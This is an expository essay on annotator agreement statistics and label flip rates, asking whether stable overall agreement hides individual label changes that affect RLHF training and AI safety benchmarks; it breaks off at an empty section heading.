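# Does Stable Overall Agreement Hide Changes in Individual Labels That Matter for AI Alignment?

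## Labels, agreement statistics and the path from labels to model behaviour

AI developers rely on annotators to make large numbers of small judgments. An annotator might read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, or read a chatbot's reply and mark it harmful or harmless. The thing being judged is an item, and the annotator's verdict is its label. The annotator is now often an AI judge, a language model that does the same job as a person. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, uses these labels to shape a model's behaviour in training and to score it in testing, so that people can decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. Dataset builders usually summarise label quality in one number, the agreement between annotators across the whole dataset.

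Suppose a company labels the same 1,200 chatbot replies twice, a few months apart. In each round, two annotators mark every reply harmful or harmless, and the company records one annotator's label for each. Both times, the annotators agree on 1,000 replies (83%), and the share recorded as harmful is the same. Yet 200 of the recorded labels have changed, 100 from harmful to harmless and 100 the other way. These numbers are invented but consistent with each other. Labelling the same items again is called reannotation, and the share of labels that differ between rounds is the flip rate, here one sixth. The question is whether a model trained or tested on the later labels would differ in ways that matter from one trained or tested on the earlier labels.

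### From a label to a model's behaviour

In one example item, a user writes that they have taken a sleeping pill every night for a year and want to stop. Reply A is advice to see a doctor first, with an explanation of why stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Reply B is a schedule for cutting down the dose. An annotator prefers A, and the two replies plus that choice make up a preference pair.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a language model on good example answers. They then train a reward model on many thousands of preference pairs, so that it gives any reply a score, and finally they adjust the language model to earn high scores. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, describe the link between labels and scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model:

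P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A leads by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it leads by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of its label. When A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Changing the label therefore reverses the direction in which this pair pushes the scores. Because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. A single score is therefore not a probability that the reply is good.

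The formula allows an annotator to label the same pair differently on different occasions. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, it predicts that about 27 labels in 100 will go to B. But it assumes that the two scores, and therefore the 27% probability, are the same for every annotator on every occasion, so that labels vary only by chance, like tosses of a biased coin. A dataset with one label per pair records only one toss for each pair. If annotators grow careless late in the day, or if new annotators care more about caution and less about usefulness, the probability changes, and the formula has no term for that change.

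Raheja and Pochhi list known violations of the model. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Annotators also differ from one another, and one cannot infer the mixture of annotators from comparisons of two replies at a time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two ways to loosen the model. One treats the annotator as switching between committed and random labelling. The other adds a number for the annotator's commitment, from 0 (the labels are random) to 1 (the formula holds as written).

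The final stage of training changes the policy, the language model that users will talk to. It raises the policy's expected score, while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to where it started. In the exact solution, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds of the policy giving reply A rather than reply B are therefore the starting odds times e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If β is 0.1, increasing r_A − r_B by 0.1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7. Real training only approximates this solution, and one label among many thousands would seldom change the score difference that much, but this is how labels affect behaviour. Some developers drop the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which applies the same logistic loss to the policy's own probabilities,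 so that each label acts on the policy directly.

Safety labels turn into scores more directly. A tester sends a model a hazardous prompt, an annotator or AI judge marks the reply safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe replies becomes a score. For *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the industry consortium MLCommons had one AI judge, LlamaGuard, label 560,170 replies. LlamaGuard flagged 27,045 of them (4.8%) as unsafe, and the human check covered 1,320. The next full version, *AILuminate* (2025), combines the labels of several AI evaluators into a single top-level grade for nontechnical readers deciding whether to release or buy a system. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, averages the 1-to-3 risk ratings of three AI judges. Its averages correlated with human ratings at 0.962, and the judges and human raters all ranked the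 models in the same order, though the judges' scores differed somewhat.

Developers also use safety labels to train models. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers use human and AI annotations to label training data, provide reward signals and evaluate models, and that they typically settle disagreements by majority vote.

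### Four ways to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across datasets, because some agreement happens by chance. Two annotators who pick labels at random will agree, on average, on half the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three.

Chance-corrected statistics take the luck out. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

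κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 and both choose "request" for 50. They split on the other 30, so A_o is 0.70. One of them used "statement" 30 times in all and the other 40 times. Had they handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, they would both have chosen "statement" on 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the utterances and "request" on 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, which makes A_e 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The annotators reached roughly a third of the agreement available beyond luck. (When one label is very common, A_e climbs,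 and kappa can be low even though the annotators agree on nearly everything.)

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from all the annotators' labels combined. For the 100 utterances above, alpha is 0.344, almost the same as kappa. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a smaller example in which two observers agree on six of ten items and alpha is only 0.095.

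Alpha's main attraction is that it works with any number of annotators, handles missing labels, and can treat small disagreements on an ordered scale as less serious than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five observers rate how newspaper articles portrayed a candidate, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 with the steps in order and 0.48 with the same steps treated as unrelated categories. They also object to kappa because it penalises annotators for using the labels at similar rates. For two annotators and unordered labels, they match alpha to Scott's pi, which pools the annotators' label frequencies. This fits alpha's formula better than Cohen's kappa, the match James (2026) gives in *Counting on Consensus*.

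For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from annotators or random error. Some variants measure the reliability of a single annotator's score and others the reliability of an average, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose items and annotator noise contribute equal variance. A single annotator's scores then have an intraclass correlation of 0.5. Averaging 13 annotators cuts the noise variance to a thirteenth, which raises the correlation to 0.93. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) makes the same point with WordSim, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 workers each rated for similarity. Researchers use only the mean ratings from WordSim, so they need to know the reliability of the mean.

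These statistics can differ widely on the same labels. In an example from *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), annotators could apply any of 31 bias labels to a sentence. Raw agreement was 0.914, but a coefficient that corrects for the pooled label frequencies was 0.232. Dropping the 20 labels that nobody had used lowered raw agreement to 0.758 and did not change the corrected coefficient. *Multi-Label Agreement* advises against reporting only a whole-dataset figure.

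### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes several kinds of reliability by the type of failure each one detects. Stability means that the same annotator gives an item the same label later. Reproducibility, which he also calls replicability, means that different annotators, working independently from the same instructions, assign the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard.

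Reproducibility is harder to achieve than stability because measures of it reflect both annotators' inconsistency with themselves and their disagreements with one another. Accuracy is harder still. Artstein and Poesio note that witnesses who share a prejudice may agree with each other and be wrong. But measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard, and such standards are rare, so Krippendorff recommends measuring reproducibility.

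Reported agreement figures nearly always measure inter-annotator agreement from one round of labelling. Papers rarely report test-retest agreement, which measures stability. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found that, out of more than 80,000, only 56 reported it. Many of the 80,000 have no use for the measure, but the researchers conclude that the field generally assumes annotators agree with themselves perfectly. One reason to skip the check is that giving annotators the same items again takes time and money. Amidei (2020) explains this in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, adding that the extra work can make annotators tired and careless, which distorts the result.

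Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) also write in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that data collection for AI is typically a one-off. They propose reporting the reliability of a single collection separately from the stability of results across repeated collections. When data has been collected only once, any claim about what another round with new annotators would produce is an inference. Hayes and Krippendorff accept this inference when similar annotators could be found elsewhere.

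Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) tested this in *Cross-replication Reliability*. Annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the emotions on faces in the same videos, using the same platform and template. The researchers calculated kappa within each city, then a version of kappa between annotators in different cities. For sadness, kappa was 0.51 in Mexico City, 0.52 in Budapest and 0.47 between the two, so agreement within each city was a good guide to agreement between them. For contentment, it was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them, which is no agreement beyond chance. Within each of those cities, annotators tended to agree on which videos showed contentment, but the videos differed between the two cities. The cities differ in culture as well as in annotators, so the contentment result is better read as showing how far two rounds of labelling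 can diverge than as predicting what would happen when a company rehires similar people.

### The argument under test

The worry about hidden label changes comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. Labels change on reannotation.
2. Overall statistics do not show which labels changed.
3. Training and evaluation are sensitive to which labels changed, and not only to how many.
4. The affected items are ones that matter for how an AI system treats people or for whether its developers judge it safe.

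Therefore, stable overall agreement can hide label changes that matter for AI alignment.

Whether labels change has to be measured, and the answer may differ between people and AI judges. The claim that overall agreement can hide such changes is closer to mathematics, although a more detailed report can recover part of what the average leaves out. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) compared two sets of labels for the steps that AI agents take when they use tools. Overall agreement was very high, with an interval of 0.971 to 0.991, but half of the 18 unmatched labels belonged to one category, where agreement was 0.816. A breakdown by category shows this concentration but not which individual items will change next time.

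Sensitivity, the claim that label changes affect models and scores, is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so scattered changes might cancel out, and a benchmark might rank models in the same order whichever labels it uses. A sceptic can also say that labels flip mostly when two replies are about equally good, so either label will do. Someone worried about hidden changes can reply that in cases like the sleeping pills, annotators may split because caution and usefulness conflict, and the recorded label helps decide which of the two the model will favour. The argument needs the same labels to be both important and able to affect models or scores, so its conclusion does not follow if training responds strongly only to changes on trivial pairs, or if important labels change but leave models and scores as they were.

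## How agreement can stay the same while individual labels change

A simple probability model shows how much we can learn about label changes from an agreement figure. In this model, each item has its own probability p of receiving its more common label. A reply that nearly all annotators would mark harmful might have a p of 0.98, while one that divides them might have a p of 0.6. Because p belongs to the more common label, it is never below 0.5, and after very many labels, the item's minority share would settle at 1 − p. For now, the model assumes that p is the same no matter who labels the item or when, and that earlier labels have no effect.

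Two fresh labels agree if both are the common label, which has probability p × p, or if both are the less common one, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So:

P(two labels agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

P(two labels differ) = 2p(1 − p)

Two labels differ about 4% of the time when p is 0.98 and 48% of the time when p is 0.6, which is close to the 50% rate for two fair coin tosses.

The probability that two labels match is p² + (1 − p)², whether they come from two annotators in a single round or from one annotator in each of two rounds. If labels are drawn afresh each round, the expected flip rate across a dataset is therefore one minus the agreement, which is why the invented example of the 1,200 chatbot replies had 83% agreement and a flip rate of one sixth. But agreement is the average of this probability over all the items, and very different sets of items can have the same average.

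### Two datasets with the same agreement

Two hypothetical datasets each contain 1,000 items labelled harmful or harmless. In the concentrated dataset, 700 items are clear (p = 0.98) and 300 are contested (p = 0.6). In the even dataset, every item has p = 0.905. In both datasets, half the items of each kind are more likely to be labelled harmful and half are more likely to be labelled harmless.

| Expected result | Concentrated dataset | Even dataset |
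| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between two annotators | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Items recorded as harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Labels that change on reannotation | 171 | 172 |
| Items that split three annotators | 257 | 258 |
| Labels that change after a majority vote of three | 139 | 49 |
| Items disputed in both of two rounds, with two annotators per round | 70 | 30 |

Both datasets have the same agreement, kappa and category totals, apart from rounding. But in the concentrated dataset, about 144 of the 171 changed labels fall on the 300 contested items, while in the even dataset every item is equally likely to change.

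The difference matters when the developer tries to make the labels more stable. Suppose it hires three annotators per item and records the majority verdict. If each annotator picks the common label with probability p, the majority picks it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For an item in the even dataset, that raises the probability from 0.905 to 0.975, and the number of labels that change in the next round drops from 172 to about 49. For a contested item, the probability only rises from 0.6 to 0.648. The concentrated dataset still has about 139 changes, nearly all of them on contested items, so tripling the labelling bill removes less than a fifth of the changes.

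The developer could have found out beforehand which kind of dataset it had by collecting four labels per item. If two annotators label every item in each of two rounds, about 70 items are disputed both times in the concentrated dataset and about 30 in the even one. Three labels per item would not have been enough here. Three annotators fail to be unanimous with probability 3p(1 − p), which is always 1.5 times the probability that two of them differ, so the third label adds no information about which dataset it is. A third label would help if the contested items mostly leaned the same way.

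*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) applies a general theorem that recovering a mixture of C types from the labels alone takes at least 2C − 1 labels per item, so two types need at least three. The concentrated dataset has four types, because both clear and contested items can lean either way, so recovering its full make-up without further assumptions would take at least seven. Machine learning datasets usually have one label per item, which is too few to recover the underlying clean labels without extra assumptions.

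Another common response is to throw out the items that annotators disagreed on. In the concentrated dataset, that removes only about half of the contested items. Two annotators agree on the other 156 by chance, and these make up 19% of the remaining items. In either dataset, about 86 of the remaining labels would change in another round.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, analysed an extreme version of the concentrated case, in which annotators always agree on easy items and choose either label with equal probability on hard ones. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often, which gives a kappa of 0.8. The 100 disagreements must all be on hard items, and the annotators should have agreed by chance on about as many more. At 95% confidence, up to 125 of the 900 agreed labels (13.8%) could be random. To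 bring that upper limit down to 5%, the annotators could disagree on only 33 of the 1,000 items.

The same model also shows that kappa can be low when most unanimous labels are not coin tosses. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is probably about 0.64, below the conventional cut-off of 0.67, yet at most 5% of the 660 labels are coin tosses. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, likewise call standard agreement measures neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality dataset.

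Real disagreement can look different from the concentrated dataset. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) compares three sets of labels that one person gave to passages from three myths, months apart. Passages with a different label every time were 0.85, 0.88 and 0.72 times as common as expected by chance, so the changes were not concentrated on a few hard passages. In the one myth with enough data to check, the person's new label matched that of the neighbouring passage 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is weak evidence because it comes from one annotator, but it is enough to show that researchers need to measure concentration rather than assume it.

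### When labels are not fresh draws

Without the assumption of fresh draws, we can no longer infer even the number of changed labels from agreement. If the same two annotators each repeat all their earlier labels in the second round, they disagree on 17% of the items in both rounds, and no label changes.

Agreement can stay the same even when every annotator changes their label on many replies. If a company rewrites its instructions between rounds, 60 replies that everyone marked harmful might now be marked harmless by everyone, while another 60 change from harmless to harmful. Agreement and the share of harmful replies would be the same in both rounds, but the labels on 120 replies would have changed. The contentment labels from Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur show how large such changes can be with real annotators.

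So one minus the agreement is a prediction of the flip rate. It will be too high if annotators have stable personal views and the company keeps the same annotators, and too low if a change in the annotators, the instructions or the AI judge shifts p.

### Changes that cancel

Category totals can stay the same simply because label changes in opposite directions cancel out. Let b be the number of labels that change from harmful to harmless and c the number that change from harmless to harmful. The flip rate depends on b + c, while the change in the harmful total is c − b. In the example of the 1,200 chatbot replies, b and c were both 100, so 200 labels changed but the harmful total stayed the same.

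When labels are drawn afresh, the number of harmful labels usually stays about the same even though individual labels change. If an item has a 60% chance of a harmful label, the chance that it goes from harmful to harmless is 0.6 × 0.4, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.6. These chances are equal for every item, contested or clear, so the expected change in the harmful total is zero. The total still varies by chance. In the concentrated dataset, 171 changed labels would typically move it by about 13 items out of 500.

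McNemar's test is the standard check for a shift in totals between two labellings of the same items. Its statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of labels that changed in each direction, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If 100 labels change each way, the statistic is zero. If 113 change one way and 87 the other, it is only 3.4. When both labellings are fresh draws from the same distribution, the test will give a significant result about one time in 20, its normal false-positive rate, whether 50 labels have changed or 400.

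The test is useful for detecting annotators who have become stricter or more lenient, but it is the wrong tool for finding changed labels. Anyone who has kept both rounds can compare them item by item to see exactly which labels changed. A developer who compares only the summaries, or has paid for only one round, cannot tell which labels changed.

### An example from tool-using agents

*Canonical Procedural Actions*, the September 2026 study comparing two sets of labels for AI agents' steps, has examples of both concentration and cancelling. In two separate sessions, an AI model labelled a retail customer-service agent's steps in 32 conversations, choosing from 24 labels. One session produced 499 labels and the other 491. Of these, 486 matched, for an overlap of 2 × 486 / (499 + 491), or 0.982.

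Half of the mismatches involved one label, which accounted for only 49 of the 990. It covers steps in which the agent fills in a detail from a customer's record instead of asking for it. In one mismatch, the agent had named the original payment method while confirming a cancellation, and only one session counted this as filling in a detail. But the sessions agreed on all 185 labels attached to the agent's use of a tool, where a simple rule based on the tool's name would have done almost as well. These easy labels made up more than a third of the data and raised the average agreement.

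The label for working out an amount of money appears 19 times in each session, but in one conversation it is on different messages. These differences cancel out in the totals. The label for refusing requests outside the agent's remit appears six times in each session, but only five of those match.

Perfect agreement on a label can also hide a distinction that the label is too broad to record. Both sessions found the same 72 places where the agent asked the customer for something it needed to make a change. But as both sessions pointed out, that label covers asking for a missing value, offering a choice and getting permission to go ahead, so it doesn't show whether the agent had permission.

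The numbers are small, and the overlap measure does not correct for chance. The study had no human labels for comparison, so it does not establish which session was right. In a handbook chapter on agreement, Artstein writes that one coefficient for a whole dataset may hide variation caused by difficult items or by differences between annotators. The study provides a real example of this problem.

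### The reliability paradox

Psychologists face a similar problem. In the Stroop task, people identify the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue. Although this effect appears in almost every group tested, it is often not a good measure of how people differ.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven well-known tasks of this kind, twice, three weeks apart. They measured whether each task put people in the same order both times, using an intraclass correlation:

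ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

For the delay in the Stroop task, the correlation between sessions was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. For the delay in a task with distracting arrows, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.57. In a task with large letters made up of small ones, the students as a group identified the large letters faster, by a similar amount in each session. But the correlation for individuals was zero, so knowing who had shown the biggest effect in the first session didn't help predict who would show it in the second.

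Experimenters favour tasks that affect everyone in much the same way, because a small spread makes an average effect easy to detect. But a small spread also means that the variance between people is small relative to the error variance, which makes individual scores less reliable. Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power* that the strength of the group effect depends on the sum of these two variances, while the reliability of individual scores depends on their ratio, so you can't infer the reliability from the strength of the group effect.

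The parallel with labels holds for totals, such as the share of replies labelled harmful. Items correspond to people, and rounds of labelling correspond to sessions. Like the group effect, the share can stay nearly the same in every round while the labels on individual items change.

The paradox does not apply to agreement. Under fresh draws, kappa is itself an intraclass correlation. A kappa of 0.66 is therefore more like the students' unreliable individual scores than their dependable average, and a developer who reads it that way can expect many labels to change. Kappa does not show which items have unreliable labels, but the paradox is not about that. The causes of unreliability also differ. The students' scores were unreliable partly because the students were so alike, whereas the concentrated dataset has many items that clearly differ from one another and 300 that annotators cannot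 settle.

Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) explain in *Clarifying the reliability paradox* that poor reliability harms comparisons between groups, contrary to a common belief. Random error does not bias the difference between the averages of two groups fixed in advance, but it widens the spread around each average. The standardised difference, which is the difference divided by that spread, is therefore multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.4, a true standardised difference of 0.8 appears as about 0.5, so researchers need more data to detect it.

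### Were agreement figures ever meant to certify single labels?

A defender of agreement figures could say that agreement describes a labelling process, and that statisticians never claimed it guarantees any individual label. The history partly supports this. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the popular threshold of 0.8 to a remark by Krippendorff, who was writing about correlations between variables rather than training data. He observed that these correlations tend to be insignificant when the labels are less reliable than that.

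Researchers' use of agreement has changed, though. Abercrombie and colleagues describe inter-annotator agreement as the long-standing indicator of dataset quality, and researchers often treat it as an upper limit on how well a model can perform. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that researchers generally accepted a whole dataset for training and testing once agreement was high enough. We should therefore ask what we can learn about a dataset from agreement, regardless of what the measure's inventors intended.

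For estimating an average, the defender is right. Suppose the developer only wants to know what share of its 1,000 replies are harmful. Under fresh draws, the random error in that share depends on the sum of p(1 − p) over all the items, which is exactly half the expected number of changed labels. Both datasets therefore give the share with the same precision, a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. It makes no difference which labels changed, and the agreement figure contains everything the developer needs to work out the error. (It does not reveal whether annotators share a bias.)

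Comparing two AI systems on the same test is less reliable. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman return to the 900 agreed items, where up to 125 of the labels may be coin tosses, and consider two systems that are equally good on all the other items. By a cautious calculation, luck alone could put one system ahead by as many as 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test. Luck might therefore explain a small gap between systems, but not a large one.

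When each label is a training target, the pattern of labelling errors matters as well as their number. Reidsma and Carletta showed this using simulated data with known true labels. They corrupted the labels to varying degrees, trained a small neural network on 2,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 more. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even when agreement (kappa) was very low. The network was more accurate than it appeared, because some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test labels. When the errors came from an annotator who overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Because the test labels had the same bias, the network could appear more accurate than it was. If the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

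Overusing a label shifts the totals, so comparing totals might reveal it. Noise on contested items is harder to detect. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that hard items probably resemble one another, so their random labels cluster in one region of the data a model learns from instead of being spread evenly. They report that some learning methods overcome this problem as the dataset grows, but that the voted perceptron, a popular method at the time, could keep misclassifying a constant share of easy items no matter how much data it had.

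Suppose a dataset has 15 items of one kind, such as questions about stopping a certain medicine, and a model learns whichever answer most of the 15 labels favour. If each item has a 90.5% chance of getting the more likely answer, the less likely answer ends up in the majority fewer than one time in 10,000. If that chance is 60%, it does so about one time in five. Two companies could then follow the same procedure, report the same agreement and train models that give opposite advice. With 300 such items, the more likely answer would be in the majority almost every time, even at 60%. Scattered changes therefore cancel out only if the model has enough similar items to learn from, and an overall agreement figure does not show whether it has.

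More detailed reporting would help. James recommends publishing the spread of labels on items and the patterns of disagreement alongside the coefficient. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the disputed items and testing whether one annotator's choice predicts the other's, which would point to a systematic difference. This test works for schemes with several labels, but not for preference pairs or harmful-or-harmless verdicts, where annotators who disagree always give opposite labels because there are only two. For these, the developer has to collect more judgments on the same items.

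## How often people change their own labels

Researchers can get more judgments by asking the same annotators again once they have had time to forget their answers. This also tests the assumption that each judgment is a fresh draw, which would be wrong if people repeated their earlier labels.

### The same items two weeks later

Abercrombie and colleagues found few reports of test-retest agreement in the literature, so they measured it themselves on four tasks. Annotators decided whether a message was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and whether a phrase referred to anything (in "it is raining", "it" does not). Each task had 50 items, all of which earlier annotators had disagreed on. The new annotators were crowdworkers in the United States with English as their first language and a perfect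 approval record. Thirty started, and 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

On average, an annotator gave the same label as before to 74.2% of the items. Two different annotators agreed on 66.7%.

The inconsistency was spread across all the annotators. The most consistent one repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%, so dropping the least consistent annotators would have done little to reduce it. If all annotators were equally consistent, chance alone would give their repeat rates a standard deviation of about 3 points, with 200 labels each. The actual figure was 4.3. Items varied more, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, compared with about 11 expected by chance with 16 annotators per item. Some items were therefore clearly less stable than others, even in a set made up of hard ones.

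Reading the items did not reveal which ones were unstable. Two postdoctoral researchers sorted them into straightforward, ambiguous and subjective. The two seldom agreed (kappa ran from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task), and once they had settled their differences, the categories had no significant relationship with how consistently people had labelled the items. The type of task was not much of a guide either. One might expect questions of logic to be steadier than questions of taste, but annotators repeated 72.6% of their labels on implication and 74.4% on offensiveness. (The implication task has three labels and the offensiveness task only two, so there is more room to differ.)

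In an earlier experiment, reported in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran had people label hate speech twice, in English and German. Annotators' average agreement with their own earlier labels was nearly the same, at 74.5%, according to the 2025 paper by Abercrombie and colleagues. The interval was similar, and the annotators came from the same recruitment site. The researchers expected labels to be less stable when the language changed, because people often judge offensive phrases more mildly in a second language, but they saw no drop in stability.

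How consistently people repeat their own labels depends on how much time passes before they label the same item again. Most of the 56 papers in the literature search repeated items within a single session, and 15 did not give enough information to work out the gap. Two deliberately varied the gap. In one, people matched words between a text and its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from a week to a month. In the other, people's ratings became less consistent as the gap grew from minutes to days. Checks within a single session therefore tend to make labels look more stable than they are.

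### Inconsistency and real differences of opinion

Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was only 7.5 points higher than their agreement with other annotators. This gap makes it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from individuals labeling inconsistently.

Suppose Ann would call a certain joke offensive on 80% of occasions and Ben on 40%. If each labels it twice, Ann's two labels differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and Ben's with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. Ann and Ben disagree with each other when she says yes and he says no (0.8 × 0.6) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.4), for a total of 56%. This is 16 points higher than their average self-disagreement of 40%, and the gap equals the square of the difference between their probabilities, (0.8 − 0.4)².

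This holds for any two probabilities a and b:

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = ½[2a(1 − a) + 2b(1 − b)] + (a − b)²

The left side is the chance that two people disagree. The first term on the right is their average disagreement with themselves, and the last term is the real difference between them. With three or more labels, the last term becomes half the sum of the squared differences across labels. The equation still holds when averaged over items and pairs of annotators, so subtracting self-disagreement from the disagreement between people gives the part due to real differences.

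| Task | Disagreement with others | Disagreement with oneself | Real differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensiveness | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
| Implication | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Reference | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 points |

On these figures, people's own inconsistency could account for about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement. If a company relabelled items like these with the same annotators rather than new ones, the share of labels that changed would fall only from about 33% to 26%.

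The real differences between annotators are larger than they look, because the formula squares them. For offensiveness, 6.1 points means that two annotators' probabilities of calling a message offensive typically differ by about 25 percentage points. For example, one annotator might find a message offensive half the time and another three-quarters of the time.

The calculation assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which would be false if people remembered what they had said. Memory makes people look more consistent than they are, so 26 points would be an underestimate. For example, if annotators remembered and repeated 23% of their earlier answers and labelled the rest afresh, their true self-disagreement would be 25.8 / 0.77, or about 33 points, and there would be no real differences left to explain.

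The calculation also assumes that each person's probabilities are the same in both rounds. If all the annotators became stricter in the second round, perhaps because of something in the news, each would disagree more with their earlier self but not with the others, and 26 points would be too high. Day-to-day moods that differ from person to person don't cause this problem, because they add equally to both kinds of disagreement. Some of the 26 points also come from lapses of attention rather than ambivalence.

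These percentages also don't apply to a whole dataset, because Abercrombie and colleagues picked items that had already caused disagreement. Including easy items would have lowered both kinds of disagreement. If a tenth of a dataset's items were like these and the same annotators never changed their labels on the rest, its flip rate would be 2.6%. Labels on even these hard items were less evenly split than labels on the contested items in the invented concentrated dataset. Two labels differed 32% of the time for the offensive messages, compared with 48% for the invented contested items.

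### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two rounds of labeling can show that a person changed a label, but estimating how strongly that person favors one label for an item takes many more. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) held up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions or the order of their details shuffled. The first study had 19 participants after exclusions. The second had 52 and showed each repeated pair twice per session.

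The researchers defined stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. One minus stability is therefore the share that went to the other patient, which is smaller than the flip rate, the chance that two of the participant's answers differ. For example, a participant who picks patient A 80% of the time picks the other patient 20% of the time, but any two of their answers differ about 32% of the time.

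In Study Two, stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient. On the three controversial pairs, it was between 85.8% and 87.9%. Allowing for the spread between participants, that means two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time on a controversial pair and at most about 2% of the time on an uncontroversial one. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. (Study One had only one pair that divided participants to the same degree, and stability on it was 89.7%.)

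In one controversial pair, the first patient was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no elderly dependents. The first patient received 52.9% of the answers, so two people chosen at random would disagree about half the time. One person answering twice would give different answers only about a fifth of the time. By the formula above, real differences between people account for about 30 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement. In all three controversial pairs, individuals' inconsistency explains somewhat less than half of the disagreement, compared with more than three-quarters in the four language tasks.

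One possible reason is that people already have values that guide their answers to the kidney question, such as rewarding a long wait or saving the most years of life, but have little to guide them when they label an ambiguous sentence. Memory may also have played a part, because people who see the same pair up to 20 times in two weeks may recognise it even when it is shuffled.

Haste explains little of the instability. On the controversial pairs, participants spent longer on answers that went against their usual choice. For the pair just described, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The instability seems to come from close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, using the Bradley-Terry model, which reward models also use, and then scored the patients with those weights. On controversial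 pairs, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped set the weights, so a participant's wavering on a pair brings its two scores closer together.

This supports the sceptic's point that people change their labels mostly on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues reply that close calls carry the most information about where a person draws the line, so a model meant to learn someone's values most needs reliable answers on those cases. They add that the choice still matters to the patients, even if the person choosing is indifferent.

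### Models fitted to different sessions

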